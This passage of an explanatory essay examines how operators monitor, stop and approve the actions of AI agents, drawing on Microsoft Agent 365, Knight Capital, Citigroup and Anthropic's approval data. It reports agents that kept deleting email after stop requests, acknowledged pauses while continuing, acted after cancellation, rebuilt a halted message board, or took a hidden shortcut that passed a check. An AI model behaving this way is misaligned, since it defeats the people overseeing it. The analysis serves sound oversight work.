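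The difference between 2.3% and 1.0% may not worry anyone over a single day, but it grows if the fault persists and the same activity stays unmonitored. Suppose the fault is a badly configured agent, and the system has an independent 80% chance of catching it each day if it receives that agent's activity. With complete coverage, five days without an alert would reduce the chance of a fault to about one in 59,000. With 70% coverage, the chance would still be about 1.6%, and more days without an alert would barely reduce it, because they provide no evidence about the other 30%. The figure for complete coverage is too optimistic, since a detector that misses a fault on Monday will probably miss it again on Tuesday, but even a better detector would not catch faults in the unmonitored 30%.

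Faults may not be spread evenly, either. An employee who starts an agent without registering it has probably also skipped the company's tests and its review of what the agent may access. If the unmonitored 30% of activity accounts for 60% of the risk, the system detects only 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of faults, and the chance that a fault occurred on a day without alerts is 3.5%. Conversely, a company that connects its most dangerous agents first could monitor 70% of activity but a much higher share of the risk.

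### What Microsoft promised and what it documented

Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing fleets of agents, is a useful case because Microsoft has published both broad claims about its coverage and detailed limits on it. When Microsoft announced it in November 2025, the company said IT leaders could track every agent in their organization, "eliminating blind spots". In the same announcement, it said the inventory would "soon" include shadow agents. Staff use these agents without the IT department's knowledge or approval, so these are the agents an inventory is most likely to miss.

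When the product went on general sale on 1 May 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that many agents on employees' devices and in the cloud were running unmanaged, and called the number of agents "a moving target". It was starting to let early-access customers discover agents on Windows devices, beginning with only one program, OpenClaw. It planned to add other widely used agents, such as Claude Code, soon afterwards.

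Microsoft's technical documentation shows that an agent can be listed while its activity is missing. As of 13 June 2026, it divided agents built on the company's Foundry platform into three types, all of which appeared in the Agent 365 registry. Prompt agents sent data on their activity, workflow agents sent none, and hosted agents sent it only if their developers built Microsoft's software kit into them. An administrator looking for errors from a workflow agent would find none, even if errors had occurred.

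On another page, as of 18 June, Microsoft told customers that agents built in Foundry send their data automatically, with no extra steps for developers. Someone who read only that page would overestimate coverage of both workflow and hosted agents.

The setting that turns on data collection can also mislead. As of 15 June, Microsoft set it to "true" by default once an organization had enabled Agent 365, but Agent 365 collected no data unless the organization also had a valid licence and an administrator had accepted the terms. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the setting shows what somebody asked for. A separate status field is a better guide because it reads "Enabled", "Disabled" or "NotLicensed" after checking the licence and consent, though it doesn't confirm that any data have arrived. If a hosted agent contains the software kit with its own instructions to send data, those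 instructions override even a setting of "false".

Some agents might not appear on the dashboard. As of 8 June, Microsoft showed administrators draft agents only if they were built in Copilot Studio, one of several Microsoft tools for building agents. A draft may be harmless, but its author may be testing it on real data. The overview page showed only the five most used platforms, although the full registry listed the rest.

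Agents on other companies' platforms reached the dashboard's list through a connection called registry sync. As of 15 June, Microsoft offered this as a preview for four outside platforms, including Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. An administrator had to start each sync by hand, though Microsoft planned to add scheduled syncs in a later release. An agent created after the last sync would stay off the list until someone ran another. Microsoft did display the date of the last sync, so administrators could see how old the list was.

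Microsoft let outside developers choose what data their agents would send, and warned that missing data would limit its analytics and security features. It also deleted activity data after 30 days, so a company that discovered a fault in an agent after six months would find only the last month's activity in Agent 365 unless it had kept a copy elsewhere. J.P. Morgan, by contrast, was able to go back over years of orders that its software had missed.

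Microsoft has since extended the product. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. Nobody knows how many agents those organizations run in total, so the share they have registered is also unknown. Microsoft was giving agents from eleven outside platforms their own identities in its access system, and expected to finish in December. The product still showed what a connected agent had done only on supported platforms, and Microsoft noted that capabilities varied between them. Some of the limits from June may no longer apply, since the company adds platforms regularly.

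Microsoft deserves credit for publishing these limits, which customers would otherwise have to discover by experiment. It also shows one of them to administrators in the product. As of 17 June, their map of agents included a count of "unmanaged agents", which lack Agent 365's risk protection and monitoring. This is much better than leaving them out, although the count can include only agents that Microsoft's software has discovered.

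Microsoft was still offering administrators a comprehensive view of all agents on its product page, *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work*, as of 24 November 2026. In the answers to common questions further down the page, it explained that agents built outside its own channels "will require additional steps" to appear. The claim was not limited to marketing, as Microsoft also promised "a complete view of all agents" in its technical overview as of 3 June. A registry can in principle list every agent even when most of their activity is missing. The claim would then be accurate about the list, but few administrators would take "a complete view" to mean only a list of names.

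### Coverage that depends on the customer

Like Microsoft, other vendors offer coverage that varies with the setup. Boomi, which sells software for connecting business systems, has a product called Agent Control Tower that gathers agents from several providers. For four of those providers, including Salesforce and Microsoft Copilot, the customer chooses how the product receives data, and as of April 2026 that choice determined whether it received any metrics. Two companies could therefore connect the same agents to the product and have very different coverage, so a buyer can't determine their own coverage from the vendor's description, even if that description is honest.

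Public information about many agents is limited. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for public information on 30 prominent agents, covering 45 fields for each. For many agents sold to businesses, they could not tell whether customers could monitor the individual steps of a run. They found no documented way to stop several autonomous products, and on some business platforms the only documented option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Disclosure about safety was worse. For 25 of the 30 agents, developers had published no results from their own safety testing.

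Missing documentation does not prove that a feature is missing. A vendor may describe its stop button only in manuals for paying customers, or may have run safety tests and kept the results private. The index is therefore good evidence of what outsiders can learn about these products, but weaker evidence of what the products can do. Missing documentation still matters to buyers, because an operator who can't find out whether a stop button exists is unlikely to use it in an emergency.

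### Estimating the denominator

The best way to measure coverage is to get a total from a source independent of the monitoring system. J.P. Morgan could have compared the number of order messages its surveillance software received with the number the exchange recorded. More than 99% were missing, so a single comparison would have exposed the gap. When announcing the penalty, CFTC enforcement director Ian McGinley told firms to use testing and other means to make sure their surveillance systems receive complete data from exchanges.

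Nobody keeps an equivalent record of all the agents in a company, but two incomplete lists can give an estimate. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. A company could treat its registry as the first catch and a scan of its network traffic as the second. Suppose the registry lists 120 agents, the scan finds 80, and 60 are on both lists. The registry then includes 60 of the 80 agents in the scan, or 75%. If those 80 are typical, the registry also includes about 75% of all the company's agents, and the total is about

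120 / 0.75 = 160

The two lists together contain 140 different agents, so about 20 more are probably running that neither method has found.

The estimate works only if being on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be on the other. An agent that an employee runs at home through a personal account will probably be missing from both, so the true total is likely to be higher than 160 and the registry's coverage lower than 75%. The estimate also covers only the number of agents, while the operator may care more about payments or access to files. Even so, an operator would learn far more from "120 agents registered, at most about 75% of the likely total" than from "120 agents, 0 alerts".

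## Stop buttons and limits that fail or act too late

Suppose the dashboard lists the faulty refund agent and correctly shows that it is paying customers twice. Stopping the agent and correcting its errors still takes six steps. The operator must notice the fault, decide to intervene and issue a command. The command must reach every process doing the work, and each process must halt what it has already begun. Finally, someone must undo the payments made in the meantime. A pause button by itself carries out only the third step, so the company can still suffer most of the loss even if the button works perfectly.

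Operators are slow to notice a fault that looks like normal business, as duplicate refunds would on a busy day. People can also fail to press a stop button when the danger is obvious and the button is within reach. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. An operator of AI refund agents has better reasons to hesitate, because the extra payments may be legitimate and a pause will leave other customers waiting.

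A stop command can fail if the operator picks the wrong agent from a long list or is away from the only computer that can send it. It may also fail to reach helper agents. A process that does receive the command may finish its current task first. This is sensible if it is halfway through writing a database record, but costly if it is processing a batch of 500 payments. The company can ask a customer to return a duplicate refund, but the customer may not return it.

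A status indicator that changes to "stopped" as soon as the operator presses the button shows only that the command was sent, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. A message such as "Stop sent to 12 agents, 9 confirmed" would warn the operator that three may still be running.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its order router, the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

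In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and stopped when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders no matter how many shares had been traded. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

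At about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began emailing warnings to a group of staff. By the opening, it had sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them.

Once the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders over about 45 minutes, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

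When the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight's main risk-monitoring screen, PMON, showed positions after the trades had happened. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, but PMON did not display limits, so viewers had to know them already. PMON also gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

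A better screen would have helped Knight's staff understand the problem sooner, but it would not have stopped any orders. Knight had not connected the $2 million limit to the software that entered orders, so the limit worked only if a person remembered it and stepped in. If the unwanted positions built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit. Knight knew how to automate such a limit, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

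Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance on when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technicians looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too, because the previous version was safe only as long as no order carried the flag.

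### What a delay costs

If an agent acts at a steady rate, the number of actions it completes before it halts is the rate multiplied by the total delay:

N = r × (time to notice + time to stop)

If an operator takes three minutes to notice a fault, and the last process halts one minute after that, an agent taking 20 actions a minute completes 20 × (3 + 1) = 80 actions. An instant stop would prevent only 20 of them, while halving the time to notice would prevent 30. In this example, how long the operator takes to notice the fault matters more than the speed of the stop button, though a fast button is easy for a vendor to demonstrate.

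The rate of actions can rise during the delay before a stop takes effect. If an agent that completes 20 actions a minute starts an identical agent two minutes into a four-minute delay, the pair will complete 120 actions by the end, instead of 80. At Knight Capital, the average was about 1,500 trades a second, so ten seconds of discussion allowed about 15,000 more trades.

The formula counts actions, which may differ greatly in the harm they do. An agent that drafts 79 harmless emails and sends one confidential file to a stranger has completed 80 actions.

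### Asking an agent to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, tried to stop an agent from deleting her email. The agent ran in OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting emails anyway. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. Yue posted her account and screenshots on X, and Willison (2026) reproduced them on his blog.

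When an OpenClaw agent began deleting her emails, Meta AI director Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini hosting it. She later wrote to the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

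Yue blamed compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to fit the model's text limit. Her inbox was large enough to trigger it, and her original instruction disappeared. That could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept deleting after three new instructions.

OpenClaw's code may explain why Yue's messages did not stop it. Before a change recorded in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the program aborted a run only if the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched. If her version worked this way, "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the model as conversation, while "stop" alone would have triggered the abort. This is an inference, as Yue does not say it herself. Within days OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised "stop openclaw" and "do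 not do that" as commands to abort.

A chat message asking an agent to stop is text that the model has to interpret. The model may not receive it until the current step ends, and may then misread it or give more weight to its earlier task. A stop control acts on the program that runs the model, so it works however the model interprets the request. OpenClaw accepts both stop requests and stop commands in the same chat, so a user can easily mistake one for the other. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, an exact stop phrase aborts the run, while by default any other message guides the run the next time the program calls the model. Ending background processes takes a separate command, which users should ask the agent to run, according to the same instructions. Yue's last resort was more dependable because it didn't require the agent's cooperation.

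An agent's reply that it has stopped is also weak evidence that it has. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, lists as one interruption failure an agent that acknowledges a pause but keeps using its tools.

### Work that continues elsewhere

Ending a process stops an AI system only if no other process is doing the system's work. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the stop controls in seven frameworks and protocols for building agents. A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel a single task but has no command to cancel all tasks. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, allows the recipient of a cancellation to ignore it. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue after the operator cancels the job.

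The software may report that an agent has stopped before it actually has. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks with small scripted programs. In each, Khan found a set-up in which an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. This can happen when a tool runs on a separate thread that the cancellation does not reach. The tests did not measure how often the fault affects users, but Khan found a few public reports of cancellation failures, including one of a workflow that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it.

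*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, describes how a stop races against tools, retries, approval requests and helper agents that may still be active. The guide requires the software to start no new tools, stop the helpers and withdraw every open approval request. If a request stayed open, someone could later approve an action from a run they believed had stopped. Such races are hard to rule out. One of the guide's own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and nobody found the cause.

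Stopping the agent at fault does little once other agents have used its output. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent issued a schedule with a wrong entry. An assistant read the schedule and began sending wrong commands to a desk lamp. When a late alert came, the lamp had typically received seven wrong commands and 13 more were on the way. Blocking the schedule then prevented none of the 13. Stopping the whole team prevented all 13 but also shut down the assistant. Emptying the queue would not have worked either. Across the study's other workflows, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when a late alert came, and the rest would come from work that had not yet started.

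The researchers' own system, Airlock, tracks which agents have read which data. It blocked all 13 lamp commands and left an unrelated automation agent running. But in a test with 63 agents, its central record fell tens of seconds behind events, and wrong actions got through after the alert in 21 of 22 runs.

Agents started after a stop can also resume the activity it was meant to end. Zhan and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI halted experiments in which supposedly isolated agents had built a message board, and that newly started agents built another within two days.

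Revoking credentials, the keys and passwords that give agents access to other systems, can stop processes the operator does not know about. If all fourteen refund agents use the same key to the payment processor, cancelling it stops the two unregistered agents along with the twelve on the dashboard. If those two use a different key, they will keep issuing refunds.

### Limits that do not wait for a person

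*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that kill switches and rollbacks will work for agents. It points out that someone must specify in advance which events trigger a shutdown, which will often be impossible for an agent working in new situations. Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, works only if that state is safe. The paper adds that people struggle to oversee many agents interacting at superhuman speed. Knight's experience supports much of this. Nobody there had foreseen that Power Peg would start running again, and the earlier version of the code was not safe to return to.

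An automatic limit can work even if no one foresaw the cause of a fault. If Knight's software had refused new orders once the 33 Account passed $2 million, it would have stopped the excess orders whether the cause was Power Peg, a typing error or a hacker. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault, because 212 orders went in and millions came out.

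The same approach would help with the agent that takes 20 actions a minute. If those actions are refunds, the company could set the payment software to block any refunds after the first 25 until a person has reviewed them. The loss would be at most 25 refunds instead of 80, however long the operator took to notice. The company could also give the agent a lease, a permission that expires unless another program renews it. With a 30-second lease, the agent could make at most ten more refunds after the renewals ended, even if the stop command never reached it.

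Making actions reversible can save even more. Suppose the company holds every refund for five minutes before sending it to the payment processor. The operator needs four minutes to notice and stop the fault, so they could cancel all 80 refunds before any were sent. Every customer would wait five minutes longer. Few would mind that for a refund, but the same delay would be intolerable for a stock trade.

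*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests letting some automated overseers stop agents, because these overseers can react faster than people. It also proposes tracking all the work that agents have delegated and providing a safe way to resume if the stop proves unwarranted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with intermediate steps such as slowing or isolating an agent before ending it. It would also make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

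Permissions can limit the damage before anyone needs to stop anything. In Zhan and colleagues' system, an agent can give a helper only permissions that the agent itself holds, and the software ends tasks that exceed their time or quota. Khan proposes an external gate that every action must pass through and that refuses any further action from a cancelled run. The gate blocked every failure in Khan's tests, but it can't stop actions that bypass it. The SEC thought Knight needed a control in much the same place, immediately before its orders reached the market.

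Perez favours such permissions because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent. Perez also offers some evidence that the technical means to stop agents are often missing. In a review of 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, Perez found no stop in roughly 80%. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for it, while for informational and economic harms, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are best read as rough.

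Automatic limits can also give a false sense of control. If the company caps each of its fourteen agents at 25 refunds, together they can make 350, so it needs a cap on the total as well. A cap high enough for the busiest day of the year will allow considerable losses on a quiet one, while a low cap will halt legitimate refunds after a product recall. The software that enforces the cap also needs current figures, because it would act late if its count ran as late as PMON's.

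Automatic limits suit payments, orders and bulk deletions because software can count these actions and the harm usually grows with the number. Limits on quantity help much less when a single action can cause the damage, such as publishing a confidential document or deleting a company's only copy of a database. The company can instead withhold permission for such actions or require a person to approve each one.

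## Warnings and approval prompts that people click through

An approval prompt asks a person to permit an action before an agent takes it. Suppose the refund company's agents must ask before paying any refund above $100. The operator sees an order number, an amount and two buttons, and clicks "Approve". The log records a name and a time, but not whether the operator spent two minutes on the customer's history or clicked after half a second. If the dashboard then shows "100% of large refunds approved by a person", most readers will assume that a person judged each one.

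Operators have understandable reasons to click without reading. If they receive 200 requests a day and need 30 seconds to check each one, checking takes 100 minutes, which they may not have. The box may not show whether the customer has already received the money, so even careful readers learn little from it. Approving takes one click and lets the work continue, whereas refusing means working out what to do instead. Faulty requests are also rare. If one in 500 is faulty, the operator will receive one about every two and a half days, and may never find out. After a month of approvals with no visible bad result, reading the box seems like a waste of time.

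In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also said they gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The researchers point out that repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or a need to keep moving, so a vendor could be wrong to read it as growing trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases an action went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Reports of failures can't show how often approval works, but they show that people sometimes approve a command with no practical way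 of knowing its effect.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Banks had this problem with warnings before AI agents. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London-based broker, set out to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators later fined the firm about £62 million in total: the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees conduct in financial markets (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024), and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large financial firms (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

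The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the value, but the price feed for the field they looked at was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader saw the number they expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

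At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The list mixed soft blocks, which a trader can override, with hard blocks, which stop an order regardless. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken almost 24 minutes. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down, and chose to override.

The warning that should have been the most useful was at the bottom of the list. The desk had a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million, and this basket triggered it. But without price data the message read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found," meaning that the system could not determine the basket's total value. An unknown value should have prompted more caution, but the system treated this warning like hundreds of lesser ones.

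A shorter list of warnings might not have been enough. According to the FCA, a second pop-up headed "Final Trade Confirmation" then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The pop-up was brief and correct, but the trader clicked "OK". Someone who has just dismissed 711 warnings and believes the order is for $58 million may treat the final confirmation as a formality.

The firm had earlier signs of the problem. In November 2020, during another incident, a trader on the same desk closed a warning pop-up and explained that traders saw it often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in the European systems were appropriate. Such monitoring might have shown that traders were dismissing warnings by habit.

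### What the blocks stopped

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, as the figures from the FCA show:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Orders that left the order system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Orders that reached the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
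| Trading system later suspended | 242 | $163 billion |

The regulators' headline figures differ because they describe different stages. The PRA emphasises the $196 billion that left the order system, while the FCA gives the $189 billion that reached the algorithm. In its press release, the FCA also says that controls blocked $255 billion, the sum of $248 billion and $7 billion. The PRA counts 65 hard-block warnings, compared with 58 cancelled orders in the FCA's notice. Some orders probably broke the limits on both value and number of shares, and so produced two warnings each.

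The hard blocks cancelled more than half the basket by value even though the trader had clicked to proceed. But they applied to each stock separately, and the limit of $2 billion per stock was 34 times the size of the entire intended sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the European desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole basket, and Citigroup added this block eleven days after the error.

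The algorithm was designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, which left time for someone to step in. Within six seconds, the trading system generated 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the covering team did not escalate them. As European markets fell, they phoned other desks and searched the news to find out why.

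Another team's monitoring software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The FCA calls the remaining eight information alerts, a name it also uses for the 284 alerts about large orders, but the PRA's figures add up only if the eight were suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering team at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

The trader missed the error despite 711 warnings and found it only after looking at a different screen. At 9:07 they opened a display of the desk's overall risk, expecting it to show that the desk was about $1.1 billion long, meaning that it would gain if shares rose. Instead it was $800 million short, and the figure was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, about 15 minutes after placing it. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

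### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Citigroup's trader could have cancelled the basket and started again, but operators of a chemical plant have to keep the process safe while the warnings arrive. When alarms come faster than operators can deal with them, engineers call it an "alarm flood."

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found in its 1997 investigation report that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. An operator who needed ten seconds to understand each alarm would have fallen behind after the first few.

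*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by the regulator HSE, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists other causes: the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would therefore have helped only in part, because the operators would still have had a false valve reading and no overview of the process.

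Operators usually acknowledge an alarm by pressing a button, which also silences it. When many alarms sound at once, they have a strong reason to press the button before they understand the alarm, so an acknowledgement is weak evidence that they understood it. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, recommends limiting the total number of alarms to what an operator can effectively monitor. This is a better starting point than asking whether each alarm might be useful, since almost any alarm is useful to somebody.

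### How people answer an agent's requests

The best data on approvals of agents' actions come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

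A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them. Anthropic therefore tested attention directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

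Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue or habit, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. The refusal rate for careful professionals could be much higher than 13.6%, but an employer would be unwise to assume so without testing.

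Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, in which a separate AI model called a classifier reviews each action before it happens. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. Testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. A company that counted on the person as a second line of defence would gain little protection. People might do better if they saw only a few requests that the classifier had already flagged.

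Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support making auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026.

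Many users had already stopped answering individual prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A dashboard showing no refused requests in these sessions would be accurate, but few people would guess that the agent had never needed to ask.

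### Approving work that looks right

Even people who pay attention may look only where the agent leads them. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 shopping, social media and video websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on the other eight. They oversaw it by watching recordings, which they could stop, and letting a recording play on counted as approval.

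Oversight often led to better results. With the pre-ticked box, for example, 80% of those overseeing the agent avoided the trap, against 33% of those working alone. The researchers' table shows improvement in ten of the 16 tasks, no difference in four and worse results in two, although they write that participants did better in 14. They also found that people overseeing the agent noticed less, reporting no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. One participant said of the product the agent picked, "I did not even see other ones."

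It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the people. Operator was the most cautious of the six agents tested and sometimes paused on its own to ask for confirmation. Participants also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, which had no downside in an experiment but would be inconvenient if they needed the product. However, they almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it. This suggests that people read infrequent prompts about actions with obvious consequences, such as placing an order.

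Approval prompts are less useful when the result doesn't reveal the mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

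Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each video frame. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. The researcher did a quick check by plotting the left and right legs, which should move alternately. This would expose a serious mix-up in the data but miss a one-frame shift, because the legs would still alternate.

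Like Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system is doing and can control it. They think builders concentrate on intervention partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. A full log is no substitute for that account because it can be too long to review. In one example they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading, to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The fieldwork is from a single laboratory and can't establish how common such errors are, but it explains why a conscientious reviewer could approve them.

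### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents makes people worse at overseeing them, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". When approval requests are frequent and rarely need refusing, people tend to judge them quickly and out of habit. People who mostly approve also lose track of what the agent is doing and gradually lose skill at the task itself, much as Bainbridge warned of plant operators.

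Training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. It is plausible, since the accidental penalty in Google's training run changed what a model disclosed.

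The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the part of the argument about habit and fatigue within a session, but it isn't evidence for or against a lasting loss of skill. A break will restore someone who is tired, but not someone who has forgotten how to do the task and needs practice.

A common reply is that experienced users stop approving every action because they have found a better way to supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. A turn is roughly the work the agent does in response to one message. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, the same study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as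 a shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and intervening when needed.

That may well be true of many users, but the figures measure how often they interrupted, not whether they chose better moments to do so. An interruption may prevent a disaster or only change the colour of a button. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the data more sceptically and concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". If experienced users' turns last twice as long, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per hour of agent work than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who grant agents more autonomy approve actions more carefully.

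Other evidence supports the reply better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be differences of taste, but they show that people are reading the plans and disagreeing with them. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for long streams of routine prompts and weaker for oversight in general. Even so, interrupting takes time, so a user who relies on it can stop an agent that spends an hour on a bad design but not one that deletes a database in a second.

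### Fewer prompts, better prompts and hard blocks

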